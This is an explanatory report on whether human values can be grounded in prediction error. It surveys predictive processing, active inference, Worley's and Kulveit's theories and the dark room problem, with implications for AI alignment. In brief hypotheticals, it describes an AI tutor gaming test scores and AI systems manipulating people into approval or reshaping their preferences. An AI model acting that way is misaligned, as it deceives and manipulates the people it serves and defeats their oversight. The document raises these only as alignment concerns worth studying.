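# Can prediction ground human values? The proposal and the targeting objections

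## What does it mean to say that human values are predictions?

Predictive processing is a family of theories in neuroscience and philosophy according to which the brain works by reducing prediction error, the difference between the input it predicted and the input it received. The theories grew out of accounts of perception, and their advocates have since extended them to action and motivation. On the boldest version, wanting is a kind of predicting. On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects to press it, and it expects that because it expects not to be hungry later. Yon, Heyes and Press give this example in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020). They doubt the bold version, which they describe as explaining behavior by predictions alone, without goals, drives or desires.

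People who work on AI have a practical reason to care whether human values are predictions. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes the alignment problem as the difficulty of ensuring that the values behind an AI system's actions match human ones, so that the system does what people really intend without harmful side effects. Solving that problem requires some idea of what a human value is. Grounding values in prediction offers an answer in terms of what brains physically do, which researchers could in principle measure.

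"Value" covers a lot here. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts a definition of values as "human abstract concepts that guide behaviour", which fits honesty better than the desire for a warm bed. Writers on the predictive brain include more. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) ask what could play the role of a desire in these theories, and their candidates range from the urge for food and shelter to judgements about chess positions and moral actions.

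### Predicting and controlling

The theory is easiest to follow in vision. The image on the retina is flat, and many solid shapes could have produced it, so the brain has to guess the shape. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (Jiang and Rao, 2021) illustrates this with a picture of footprints that look sunken one way up but seem to bulge towards the viewer when the picture is turned upside down. In the brain's model of how scenes produce images, light comes from above, so the shading in the upside-down picture fits a bump better than a hollow. The brain's model is an example of a generative model, which is a system's probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world produce its inputs.

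In the version that Jiang and Rao review, higher areas of the cortex send predictions down to lower areas, and the lower areas send back errors, which correct the predictions. The size of the correction depends on precision, the weight that a prediction or a piece of evidence carries. Someone crossing their own bedroom in the dark relies on the remembered layout and gives little weight to the dim shapes in front of them, but in an unfamiliar hotel room they give the shapes more weight.

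So far the error changes the model, but it could also change the world. Suppose two devices are in a room at 14 degrees. Each has the number 20 stored in it and a thermometer that reads 14, a difference of six degrees. The first device lowers its stored number to 14. The second keeps its number at 20 and runs the heating until the room reaches 20. Both bring the difference to zero, but the first does it by correcting its number and the second by warming the room. Revising the number is prediction, while running the heating is control. In the second device, 20 is a set point, the value a control system works to keep its input at. Both devices fit the description "minimises the difference between its stored number and its input", so that description doesn't distinguish prediction from control.

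Active inference extends predictive processing to action. The agent changes the world so that its predictions come true. The idea is associated with the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's claim that living things act so as to narrow the gap between what they expect and what they sense. Some readers find the vocabulary a hindrance. *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* argues that a thermostat is easier to understand as an ordinary feedback control system than as a case of active inference. In *Translating Predictive Coding Into Perceptual Control*, Scott Alexander (2019) drew up a glossary between Friston's theory and perceptual control theory, which treats behaviour as a way of keeping perceptions at set values. "Prediction" corresponds to "set point", and "prediction error" to "deviation from the set point".

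Alexander argues for the glossary with the example of a person who is freezing outdoors and goes inside. In the predictive vocabulary, that person "predicts" a comfortable temperature and acts to remove the error. But in any ordinary sense of the word, someone who steps outside in Antarctica predicts that they will be cold. Alexander thinks the two theories are the same underneath, and that the confusion arose because researchers who extended the mathematics from perception to motivation kept the vocabulary, which had made good sense for perception. One of the points in dispute is whether the wording is the only problem.

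Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. Beliefs should change to fit the world, while desires are satisfied when the world changes to fit them. Yon and colleagues want to keep this distinction even for states far below conscious thought, with belief-like states tracking what is probable and desire-like states tracking what is valuable to the agent. Defenders of the bold version reply that a single kind of state can have either direction of fit, depending on its precision.

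A thermostat reading six degrees below its set point has an error, but nobody thinks it minds the cold, as a person in the same room does. Valence is the positive, negative or neutral quality of an experience, or the brain signal behind it, and a theory of human values has to account for it. Valence might be something separate from the error, or it might be what error is in creatures like us.

### Four claims under one slogan

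"Human values are predictions" can mean at least four things, and arguments about it often slide from one to another:

- The machinery claim: the brain implements values with predictive machinery, of the kind it uses for perception.
- The valence claim: good and bad simply are falling and rising prediction error.
- The notation claim: one can write any preferences as a probability distribution.
- The forecasting claim: a person's values are whatever best predicts that person's behaviour.

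Each of them can be true while the other three are false.

The machinery claim is about how the brain is wired, and physiologists can gather evidence on it. Jiang and Rao report experiments that found neurons in the visual cortex of rodents that respond when what the animal sees doesn't match its own running. This is evidence of error signals in perception, but it would take more to show that wanting works the same way. They also mention models in which the chemical messenger dopamine signals a reward prediction error, the gap between the reward an animal predicted and the reward it got. These models are predictive throughout, but they take reward as given, as the thing the animal predicts. In them, a reward bigger than expected is both a prediction error and good news for the animal. So the brain could use predictive circuits to implement its values even if good and bad are more than decreases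 and increases in error.

The valence claim doesn't depend on the machinery claim either. Feelings might follow the rise and fall of prediction error while choices depended on something else, such as a stored record of how rewarding each action had been. Gordon Worley, a writer on AI alignment, made the valence claim the core of a theory of human values.

The notation claim belongs to mathematics. *Active inference* (2019) gives the recipe:

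$$P(o) = \sigma(U(o))$$

Here $U(o)$ is the utility of an outcome $o$, a number for how much the agent likes it. The softmax function $\sigma$ raises $e$ to the power of each utility and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the only outcomes are a warm room with utility 2 and a cold room with utility 0. The warm room then gets probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, about 0.88, and the cold room gets about 0.12. Taking the logarithms of these probabilities gives back the utilities, apart from an added constant that doesn't change the ranking.

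These probabilities needn't be anyone's forecast. A tenant with a broken boiler can have exactly this distribution and still know that the room will be cold tonight. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) gives a harsher example, in which someone born into poverty may find it highly probable that they will go without basic goods, but does not prefer this. Equating utility with log probability therefore requires a further assumption, that the outcomes an agent likes are also the ones it holds probable. Free energy theorists typically stipulate this.

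The translation can also change behaviour. *Active inference* points out that maximising reward means trying to spend all one's time in the best state, whereas matching a distribution means spending time in each state in proportion to its probability. With the numbers above, an agent that strictly matched the distribution would spend about an eighth of its time in the cold. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025), which connects the economist's utility function to active inference, finds that the two kinds of agent are identical when the agent can observe the full state of its world, but that their objectives differ when it can observe only part.

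The notation claim doesn't depend on how brains work. One could write a chess program's preferences as probabilities and learn nothing about how the program works. Now suppose that someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. No assignment of probabilities can rank the three drinks that way, so the notation claim as it stands fails for that person, even though their brain might still run on prediction.

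Under the forecasting claim, a person's values are whichever set of wants best allows an observer to predict what the person will do, regardless of what goes on in the person's head. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, is a related approach. One difficulty comes up in the discussion under *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*. When such a model fails to predict what somebody does, it may be wrong about the person's wants or about their reasoning, and an observer can't tell which without further assumptions.

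A case from *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* shows how widely the claims can differ. In it, a person's generative model strongly predicts failure and suffering, and the person acts in ways that bring the failure about. The machinery is predictive, and an observer could forecast the behaviour very well by treating failure as the goal. Most people would still hesitate to say that this person values failing. A defender of the forecasting claim has to either accept that the person values failing or find a reason to set this forecast aside.

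### The targeting problem

Many objections to the predictive account share the claim that wanting something means aiming at an outcome, and that prediction alone doesn't determine what that outcome is. These objections have no settled name, so this report calls them "the targeting problem". The problem consists of four questions: which outcome is the target, what makes the agent steer toward it, what it refers to in the world, and how anyone could give it to an AI.

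A thermostat raises none of these questions because people have already answered them. The tenant set the dial to 20, the manufacturer wired the switch to the boiler, and the installer chose which air to measure by deciding where to put the sensor. To change the target, someone turns the dial again. Nobody sets up a brain this way, so a theory of values has to answer the questions some other way. Suppose a mother wants her nine-year-old son, who is failing fractions, to understand them.

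If the predictive account is right, her brain is predicting many things this evening, including that he will sulk, that the kettle will click off in a minute, and that he will probably fail the fourth test after three bad ones. It may also predict that he will understand fractions. On this account, that last prediction is what she wants, but the others are predictions too, so something has to distinguish it as the target.

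Suppose something in her does predict that he will get it. His fourth bad mark contradicts that prediction. She could remove the error as the revising device did, by concluding that he is never going to get it. Instead, she keeps her expectation and tries to help him, clearing the table and cutting an apple into quarters. The proposal has to explain why the error changes what she does rather than what she expects. Yon and colleagues describe a continuing disagreement about this. Critics hold that predictions lack the motivational force to work as desires unless one makes implausible assumptions about what is wired into the model. Proponents answer that shifting the weight between prediction and evidence is enough.

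The mother would say she cares whether her son understands fractions, but her senses give her only marks on paper and his answers when she quizzes him. A boy who had memorised the answers would bring home the same marks and, for a week or so, talk the same way. A prediction about her own inputs therefore doesn't yet distinguish a son who understands from one who only seems to. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* formalises this link between a value and the world. In that framework, a value gets its meaning in a given domain from a function that assigns each thing in the domain a number according to how well it accords with the value. For the mother, the function would have to score the boy's grasp of fractions, not his test paper. The function may also not cover every case. *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* warns that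 extending values beyond the region where a person's generative model is valid could be ill-defined. The mother's idea of understanding comes from classrooms and exercise books, and it may not clearly settle whether a boy who does every sum with an AI's help understands fractions.

Now the mother hands the job to an AI tutor. If its designers specify test scores as the target by hand, they can expect what *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* calls teaching to the test, where the measure replaces what it was meant to measure. The usual alternative is value learning, in which an AI infers what people value from their behaviour, speech or brains. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) motivates this approach by arguing that designers who specify values by hand are prone to get them wrong. But a tutor that learns by watching the mother sees her check the marks every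 Friday and cheer up when they rise, and could reasonably infer that she values marks. Her preferences may also change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects to aligning a system with a snapshot of what people want, partly because satisfied preferences look the same whether the system respected them or shaped them. A tutor that aims at her approval could earn it by teaching her son fractions or by gradually getting her to care about the marks.

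## Why would anyone ground human values in prediction error?

Theories of good decision-making usually start by assigning a numerical reward to each state of the world. The value of a state is its own reward plus the rewards an agent can expect to collect afterwards, and behaviour is optimal if it maximises value. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, object that this is circular, because value is then whatever optimal behaviour maximises. This approach also leaves open where the rewards come from. They point out that it would be hard to write a reward function that explains why someone is reading their paper.

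Their alternative does without rewards. The value of what an agent senses is the logarithm of its probability under the agent's own generative model:

$$V(s \mid m) = \ln P(s \mid m)$$

Here $s$ is the sensation and $m$ is the model. Statisticians call this quantity the log-evidence for the model, so on this view value is evidence, and an observation is more valuable the more probable the model made it. Suppose someone's model gives a probability of 0.9 to a body temperature near 37 degrees and 0.001 to one near 41. The normal temperature then has a value of about −0.1 and the fever has a lower value, about −6.9, without any separate penalty for fever.

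The argument for treating improbable states as bad starts from the fact that living things keep themselves within a small range of the states they could be in. For a given kind of creature, the states in that range are the probable ones, and straying far outside it tends to be fatal. An agent will stay inside the range if its model reflects that range and it acts to avoid surprising sensations. Prior beliefs, which are what the agent assumes before any evidence arrives, take the place of rewards. The agent assumes that it will be in certain states and makes this true by acting. This works only if the assumption is a stubborn prediction, held so firmly that the agent removes the error by acting rather than by revising the prediction.

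The attraction for a theorist is that perception and action now follow one rule. An agent can't calculate surprise directly, because that would mean adding up every hidden cause that could have produced its sensations. It can calculate a quantity called free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise:

$$F \geq -\ln P(s \mid m)$$

Perception lowers $F$ by improving the agent's guess about the hidden causes. Action lowers it by changing the sensations.

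### A car that expects to be parked

Friston and colleagues tried the idea on a standard puzzle from control theory. A car has to park partway up the side of a valley, but its engine is too weak to climb there directly, so a program that always moved towards the goal would never reach it. The car has to go up the opposite slope first and use the momentum from the run back down.

The simulated agent had no reward function. It had a prior belief that after 16 time steps it would be standing still at the parking place, and a model of how each of five levels of acceleration would move the car. It worked backwards from the expected ending to the states that could have led there, inferred which accelerations it was about to apply, and applied them. The car moved away from the target, then came back with enough speed to reach it, and the route the agent expected changed little along the way. A thermostat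 can't take a detour like this, so "acting to make a prediction true" evidently covers more than simple feedback. But the agent already knew how the car behaved, so the simulation demonstrates planning rather than learning.

Friston and colleagues also claim that beliefs can describe behaviour that values can't. A value function assigns a value to each state, and the agent moves towards states with higher values. But a person who is walking repeats the same sequence of postures, and value can't keep rising through a sequence that returns to its starting point. A prior belief about the order of postures can describe such a cycle. This is an advantage for describing movement, but it is less clear whether it matters for human values, since the things people say they value are rarely cycles of posture.

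The case for getting rid of rewards altogether is weaker. It rests on the complete class theorem, which says that any admissible decision rule (roughly, one that no other rule matches in every case and beats in some) is optimal for at least one combination of prior beliefs and costs. Different combinations can produce the same decisions, and Friston and colleagues use this freedom to move all the costs into the beliefs. But the theorem is equally compatible with keeping some of the costs separate.

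The researchers had to specify where the car should park. They wrote the parking place into the model as a prior belief about the final state, which they describe as the desired one. Later models also encode goals this way. In *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference* (2019), for example, goals are prior beliefs about the outcomes that actions can produce.

In one part of their paper, Friston and colleagues derive a prior instead of assuming it. They conclude from their assumptions about self-organisation that agents expect to point their sense organs wherever this will leave them least uncertain. They then calculated which parts of a picture of Nefertiti would be most informative to an agent that believed it was looking at her. The ear, the eye and the mouth scored high, and these seem to be the kinds of places where people look. This explains looking well, but it doesn't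 explain why a hungry person would prefer a full plate to an empty one when both are equally informative.

### Worley's theory of good and bad

Gordon Worley brought this way of thinking to AI alignment in October 2019. He intended his theory to be compatible with Friston's, but he admitted that he didn't understand Friston's in detail and found control systems easier to think about.

On Worley's account, the brain is a hierarchy of control systems, or at least behaves enough like one for the model to be useful. Each system works to keep down the error in predicting its own input, and some have set points that change slowly or never. A system sends a positive signal up the hierarchy when its error is low, a negative signal when its error is high, and a neutral signal when it has too little information for either. People call the experience of these signals moving up the hierarchy "good",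 "bad" or "neutral".

In Worley's account, familiar things feel good by definition because they are easy to predict, and people feel a loss when those things change. People who are hard to predict seem creepy. Feelings are mixed when different control systems in the same hierarchy send opposite signals. For example, someone who moves abroad for a better job might feel relief about money but discomfort in an unfamiliar kitchen. Desire is the feeling of noticing a high error and taking an action that the brain predicts will lower it by making something happen. In aversion, the action lowers the error by preventing something. Worley also attributes mental illness partly to set points that update at the wrong rate and so fit old circumstances better than present ones.

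Worley acknowledges that such examples are limited evidence. He compares the theory to evolutionary psychology, where it is easy to make up a plausible story for nearly anything, and says he can't do the experiments that would settle whether the brain contains control systems of this kind. He proposes using the theory as a provisional foundation, betting that any replacement will have to agree with many of its predictions. Pleasant surprises and dull routines seem to be counterexamples, and Worley responds by adding set points for surprise itself.

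### Looking inside instead of watching

Worley agrees with the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong that nobody can learn human values from evidence without first making some normative assumptions. Worley proposes grounding values in prediction error because he would rather take those assumptions from basic physical facts about brains than from anything that cultural or perceptual biases could have distorted, since a powerful AI might make such a bias permanent.

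Armstrong was working on an improved form of inverse reinforcement learning. Worley objects that any such method relies only on behaviour, which leaves a large gap between the evidence and what is going on inside the person. The AI tutor that watches a mother check her son's marks every Friday has to infer what she wants from what she does. A small mistake may do little harm while the tutor is weak, but a much more capable system would optimise strongly for whatever it had inferred, and the result could drift further from what she wanted as the optimisation got stronger.

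Worley claims five advantages for his own theory over inferring values from behaviour:

- It is parsimonious. One mechanism, repeated up the hierarchy, replaces a complicated specification of values with many corrections to fit what people do.
- It needs little inference. If the theory is right, the only room for error is in measuring the activity of neurons.
- It captures internal states as directly as possible.
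- It works for irrational agents as well as rational ones, without modification.
- It is flexible. If control theory turns out to be the wrong model, the broader idea of the brain as a maker of probabilistic inferences is probably close enough for the work to carry over.

The fourth advantage is the most interesting, because an observer of behaviour alone can't tell unusual desires from bad reasoning. If good and bad are signals in the brain, then when a man who says he wants to save money buys a third guitar, an observer could in principle examine those signals as well as the purchase. But the second and third advantages exist only if the theory is true, so they give us reason to hope it is true but no evidence that it is. Even an AI with perfect readings of the signals would still have to infer what they are about, and one commenter worried that it might conclude that everyone wants heroin.

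Worley gave two main reasons to believe the proposal when a critic in the discussion asked for them. One is simplicity. He thinks control systems are the simplest things one might reasonably call alive or conscious. The simplest thing a control system can do with an input, apart from ignoring it, is to test how far it is from a set point. Worley argues that if valence has a simple origin, this test is the obvious candidate, and that anyone who proposes something more complicated should explain why a signal of distance wouldn't be enough.

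Worley also argues from experience. The abhidharma, a body of Buddhist psychology, teaches that a positive, negative or neutral feeling immediately follows every contact between the senses and the world. Worley had noticed something similar in his own meditation before he came across the theory, and he thinks any account of value should explain why every experience seems to have a valence.

The critic accepted the observation about valence and much of the appeal of simplicity, and added in Worley's favour that people tend to confuse "normal" with "good" and "weird" with "bad". But the critic denied that any of this supports prediction in particular. Controllers could pass wishes to one another separately from predictions. Artificial neural networks already send signals forward and corrections back in a similar way, and engineers can train them on tasks that have nothing to do with forecasting.

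The critic also argued that even if every small controller in the brain had its own good and bad, it wouldn't follow that anyone would feel them all, because people can't report most of what happens in their neural circuits. Worley agreed that this was a good point and said he hoped better brain imaging would settle it. Until it does, the meditation evidence supports the claim that valence is everywhere in experience, which a theory has to explain, but does little to show whether this theory explains it.

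### Kulveit's committee

Jan Kulveit had published a related model the year before, in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*. He also assumes that the brain runs on prediction error and generates action with the same machinery as perception. But he thinks its goals come from outside this machinery, and his best guess is that evolution inserted them. A subprogram tracks some variable, "predicts" a desirable state for it, and signals an error when the variable departs from that state. The variable can be as simple as hunger or as complicated as social status, which takes a lot of computation to track.

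In this picture, only the predictive engine plans. It models the world and generates actions, while the subprograms pick out the features of its model that are relevant to them and insert errors when they detect a problem, whether in present conditions or in a plan. Someone considering a walk home through a dangerous district could therefore feel uneasy before leaving, because a subprogram has already inserted an error in response to the planned route. Kulveit compares the arrangement to one planning process that answers to a committee.

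In Kulveit's account, emotions are another channel. When a higher level of the brain recognises a lion, lower levels release chemicals into the body, and the resulting sensations return to the brain more like sensory data than like a judgement. Kulveit suspects that this is how genes get a reward signal into the system. When he read Worley's theory, he thought it sounded close to a restatement of his own, with simplifications he considered unhelpful. It omitted the signals from the body and the way evolved priors come to behave like agents, and it added the label of a theory of human values.

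Kulveit, who is sympathetic to the proposal, was 95 per cent confident in predictive processing as an account of perception and 60 per cent confident in active inference as a basic design of the brain. He was only 10 per cent confident that Friston's account fully explains goals, and 80 per cent confident in his own hypothesis about competing subsystems. He thinks that minimising prediction error alone produces a system that models the world, and that adding action makes it an agent, but that its motivation still needs a source.

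Worley and Kulveit draw nearly opposite lessons for AI from this shared starting point. Worley hopes that a predictive theory will make values easier to infer. Kulveit thinks it shows why inferring them is hard, because motivations affect the world only through generative models full of ordinary beliefs, and the two can hardly be separated. A person's actions also result from bargaining between subsystems, and there may be no single set of preferences behind them.

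Suppose a woman gets a job offer in another city and leaves the letter unanswered for three weeks. A system that learns from her behaviour would record that she did nothing, and might infer that she is indifferent. In Kulveit's model, she may have done nothing because two strong subsystems are deadlocked. If a system asked her questions instead, one about her ageing parents would activate one subsystem and one about her career would activate another, so the system could get nearly any answer by choosing its questions.

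For this reason Kulveit thinks that "aligning an AI with a person" can mean several things:

- The AI could follow what the person would approve of, without asking. A capable system might then learn to manipulate people into approving.
- The AI could ask as it goes along, which gives it power over which subsystem answers.
- The AI could model the whole person, including the bargaining. But if it then gives the model more computing power than the person has, some subsystems may gain more than others, and the bargain may come out differently.
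- The AI could simply try to do what the person wants it to do. This leaves it to find some part of the mind that it can consistently serve, and there may be no such part, or more than one.

Kulveit suggests that many of a person's preferences are mostly a wish to have preferences that suit the people around them, and that the person forms these preferences by simulating those people. An AI that studied one member of a close group of five might then do worse than one that studied all five together. He also warns against relying on what people say about themselves. If the part of the mind that talks deals mainly with social rules and justifying the person's actions, an AI that learned from it would pick up society's norms and miss much of what the person values. He does expect the mind's subsystems to agree on some things, such as that it is better not to die a horrible death.

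One critic replied that most of these difficulties don't depend on predictive processing. Separating an agent's beliefs from its wants based on its behaviour is already a problem for ordinary expected utility theory, and anyone can model a mind as a group of agents without invoking prediction. That seems right, and Kulveit himself says he is more confident in the research questions than in the details of his model. But the model does show that a predictive theory of values needn't make values easy to extract. If he is right that the mind is a group of agents, the error signals that Worley wants to measure come from different agents, and someone would still have to decide how to combine them.

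### From predictions to set points

The discussion of Worley's theory kept getting stuck, and one commenter blamed the word "prediction". The commenter in effect sorted models of the future by their direction of fit, calling the belief-like ones predictions and the desire-like ones intentions. On this view, a fixed "prediction" that a control system can satisfy only by changing the world isn't really a prediction. The commenter thought Worley's theory made very good sense, but only if each fixed prediction was read as a "set point".

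Worley accepted this. He was happy to talk only of set points if that avoided confusion, and guessed he had picked up the other usage from the literature. Elsewhere in the discussion he went further, saying it increasingly looked as though he just meant generic homeostatic control systems, which hold a quantity steady. The part that excited him was the idea that the error signal is valence and that valence grounds value.

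We can change the vocabulary and still claim that good and bad feelings indicate the distance from a set point. That claim is substantive and could be false. The advice to look for values in the brain's own signals also still applies.

Some of Worley's examples hold up less well. A person born into poverty who rightly expects to go hungry makes almost no forecasting error but is still far from the set point for food. This conflicts with Worley's claim that familiar things feel good by definition because they are easy to predict. Because the two kinds of error can differ, Worley needs to explain which one feels bad. The examples of creepy strangers and rearranged kitchens suggest forecasting error, while hunger suggests distance from a set point. Worley suspects that the neocortex mostly revises its predictions freely and that other parts of the brain hold hard-to-change set points that evolution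 established. This may well be true, but it gives the brain both kinds of error without explaining how each one feels.

The argument from simplicity also has a problem. Worley's critic pointed out that many animals get far less sex than would satisfy them, and that the level that would satisfy them evolved because it helped them reproduce, not because it predicted anything correctly. One can call that level a skewed prediction, but then one has to specify the skew, which contains all the information about what the animal wants. The critic thought it would be at least as simple to say that the brain minimises some kind of error, without mentioning prediction. *Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing* (2022) makes the same point about the architecture in general, which is compatible with any goal because it specifies that the brain minimises errors but not what the errors are between.

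Friston needn't make Worley's concession. On his account, the priors really are beliefs about the states that a certain kind of creature will occupy, and they are accurate for the creatures that survive. An animal that expects to be fed and acts on that expectation usually does get fed, because otherwise its kind would have died out. This defends the word "prediction" better than anything Worley offered. The account fits body temperature well, because healthy people are near 37 degrees nearly all the time. It fits less well when creatures persistently want what they seldom get, like a mother who still wants her son to pass after he has failed three tests in a row.

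## Why would a predicting agent act instead of changing its prediction?

An agent that aimed only at accurate predictions could go into a dark, silent room and stay there. Nothing happens in the room, so once the agent had learned to expect darkness and silence, it would hardly ever be wrong. People don't live like this, and most would find even a few hours of it dull. Critics of predictive processing call this the dark room problem. *The Problems with Prediction* describes it as a cluster of related concerns rather than a single argument, which fits how the problem changed as people answered it.

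Colin Klein's *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) traces this objection to a remark in a 1992 paper by David Mumford, who thought the cortex works toward perfect prediction of the world and compared that state to Nirvana. Klein considers the problem serious and argues that attempts to solve it with predictive machinery either get behaviour wrong or require an unmanageable amount of computation.

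### How surprising is a dark room?

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is written as a conversation between an information theorist (Thornton), a physicist (Friston) and a philosopher (Clark). The theorist begins with a dilemma, which arises because how surprising an event is depends on how the agent interprets the situation. Players running round the edge of a pitch would be surprising at a football match but not at an athletics meeting. If we may credit an agent with any interpretation we like, we can describe whatever it does as reducing its surprise, and the theory becomes true by definition. Without any interpretation, a sensation is surprising only if it is rare in the agent's raw data. The theory is then no longer true by definition, but it has the foolish implication that the agent should go to the nearest dark room and never move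 again.

The physicist answers by distinguishing two quantities. $H(s)$ is the entropy of the sensations $s$, which measures how much they vary. $H(s \mid m)$ is their average surprise for an agent with the model $m$. The free energy principle is about $H(s \mid m)$, which can be high in a dark room even though $H(s)$ is low. Suppose an agent's model gives light a probability of 0.99 at any moment and darkness 0.01. In unbroken darkness the agent's sensations don't vary, so $H(s)$ is zero, but every dark moment has a surprise of $-\ln 0.01$, about 4.6. A lit moment would have a surprise of about 0.01. The physicist points out that some animals are adapted to caves, and for them the probabilities might be reversed.

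Some writers think the physicist's reply settles the dark room problem. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) calls the problem a "misapprehension" about the meaning of surprise. The reply shows that unvarying sensations can be very surprising. But the physicist admits that it contains a tautology, since it amounts to saying that dark-room agents can exist only if they can exist. He compares this to the tautology in natural selection. The philosopher worries that the theory is a little too accommodating because it is compatible with so many ways of living.

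The reply also doesn't explain why anyone would leave the room. A person who finds darkness surprising can reduce the surprise by leaving or by getting used to the dark, and the physicist himself lists changing one's predictions as a way to reduce surprise. Hunger doesn't obviously solve the problem. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) quotes Klein's observation that someone lying in the room with their eyes shut could predict perfectly well that they would get more and more hungry and then die. If they expected every pang, no prediction error would push them towards food.

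Ordinary thirst raises the same puzzle. If wanting a drink is predicting that one is drinking, a thirsty person could instead predict that they won't drink. Sun and Firestone point out that this may well be easier than finding water.

Friston answers that agents also make predictions about themselves, perhaps including the prediction that they don't linger in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone accept that this would get the agent to leave, but they object that the same kind of answer could be given for any behaviour. They compare it to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's use of reinforcement to explain behaviour. Skinner said that people who talk to themselves or play music in private, when nobody rewards them, are reinforcing themselves. Noam Chomsky objected that "reinforcement" then explained nothing, because one could say the same about anything a person did. In the same way, someone could say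 that people dance because they predict they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict they will do good deeds.

### Optimistic predictions

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), reply that agents have to be biased towards expecting good outcomes. An animal in a famine continues to expect enough glucose, and this keeps it looking for food. The bias has to be limited, because an agent that expects too much is soon disappointed and loses confidence in its later expectations.

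Van de Cruys and colleagues cite placebo treatments as evidence. Confident expectations of pain relief affect responses as far down as the spinal cord, and the effect changes when experimenters change how confident people are. This is good evidence that an expectation can alter the body, but the body supplies that relief by itself, whereas the person in the dark room has to get up and find food. Van de Cruys and colleagues also mention that people with clinical depression seem to be both more realistic and less motivated. That fits their account, although the low motivation could instead be causing the lower expectations.

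They answer the charge of triviality by arguing that everyday explanations can be just as trivial. Saying that people give to charity because they want to act charitably also explains very little. They claim that once researchers specify a creature's body, surroundings and initial expectations, the rest of its behaviour must follow from minimising long-term prediction error. Their point about everyday explanations is fair, but their claim relies heavily on the initial expectations to explain behaviour.

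In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone respond by first improving the room. They add a drip with the right balance of electrolytes, a thermostat, and whatever else the body needs. This "Homeostatic Room" fulfils every bodily expectation, but people still wouldn't stay. A defender can add optimistic predictions about friends and hikes, but Sun and Firestone object that being optimistic roughly means expecting what one wants. An ascetic might optimistically predict a day of solitary meditation, while someone else predicts a feast. So the theory still needs desires, which it was supposed to replace, to pick out the right predictions.

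*The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* treats the dark room problem as easy to dismiss, and also objects to this use of "optimism". By the same reasoning, an agent that sought out dark rooms would be optimistically expecting its own characteristic conditions.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, give a different reason to leave the dark room. Leaving increases prediction error for a while, but what the agent learns outside lets it predict better later, so an agent that minimises error over the long run should be curious. They formalise this with expected free energy, a score for plans that rewards useful information among other things. Sun and Firestone ask whether the long run is a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. They also mention a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip, with little time left to benefit from better predictions.

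A defender could drop the word "optimistic" and claim only that people have certain predictions that resist evidence, whatever their content. We would still need to know how this resistance makes anyone act.

### Weighing 20 degrees against 17

Suppose someone's brain predicts that the room is at 20 degrees, and the evidence from their skin indicates 17. If the uncertainty in each follows the usual bell curve, the best estimate is an average of the two, weighted by precision:

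$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\pi_p \times 20 + \pi_e \times 17}{\pi_p + \pi_e}$$

Here $\pi_p$ is the precision of the prediction and $\pi_e$ is the precision of the evidence. If the prediction has precision 9 and the evidence has precision 1, the estimate is $(180 + 17)/10$, or 19.7 degrees. With the precisions swapped, it is $(20 + 153)/10$, or 17.3 degrees.

If a brain gives more weight to the evidence than to its prediction, its estimate ends up 0.3 degrees from the evidence, which leaves very little error for action to remove. If it gives more weight to its prediction, the gap is 2.7 degrees. The prediction then has too much weight for the brain to close the gap by revising its estimate. On this account, the brain can only act to change the evidence, which means getting warm.

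Junker and colleagues explain that, on this account, the brain produces movement by predicting the sensations it would receive if the movement had already happened, such as the feeling in the muscles and joints of a raised arm. The resulting errors trigger reflexes, which move the arm until those sensations arrive. Van de Cruys and colleagues give this as the main solution to the thirst puzzle. Precise predictions about the body's position are particularly suited to producing action, and the brain's model also includes expectations about when to act and when to revise its predictions.

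This answer is clear for moving an arm but less clear for warming a cold room, because no reflex makes a cold person turn up the thermostat. The prediction of 20 degrees would first have to produce a prediction of walking to the thermostat, and something would have to select that movement from all the others the person could predict.

A prediction with a precision of 9 also gives way as evidence accumulates. If the brain counts every reading of 17 degrees as separate evidence with precision 1, nine readings bring the estimate down to 18.5. After 81 readings it is 17.3, which the brain with the opposite weights reached after one reading. To last through a long cold evening, the prediction has to be so precise that no realistic amount of evidence would change it, or the brain has to exempt it from learning.

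But people do revise the predictions that are supposed to be stubborn. Sun and Firestone, following Klein, consider the prediction "I drink water when I'm thirsty". Someone on a religious fast or hunger strike stops acting on it. We could add exceptions, but nobody is born knowing about fasting rituals, so the exceptions would somehow have to be added after birth to a prediction that can't be revised. Klein later developed this into an argument about how people learn new values, using contaminated water as the example.

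Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that precision shifts. For a hunger striker, ideological expectations temporarily have more precision than expectations about the body. They describe direction of fit as a constant negotiation that depends on how confident the agent is that its actions can bring about the expected state. Their example is a child who sees herself as a maths whiz, finds out that she isn't that good at maths, and revises her expectation, so that what worked as a goal becomes more like a belief.

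This makes the theory more flexible, but it ties wanting closely to confidence. The child may stop expecting to be good at maths and still wish she were. If the single state has become an accurate belief about her ability, the theory needs another state for the wish.

### Can the agent feel the cold?

The brain that trusted its prediction estimated 19.7 degrees in a room at 17. If this estimate is also its belief about the room, it believes the room is almost warm enough. If the temperature falls to 14, the estimate falls only to 19.4. So the weighting that is supposed to make the agent fetch a jumper also makes it barely notice the cold.

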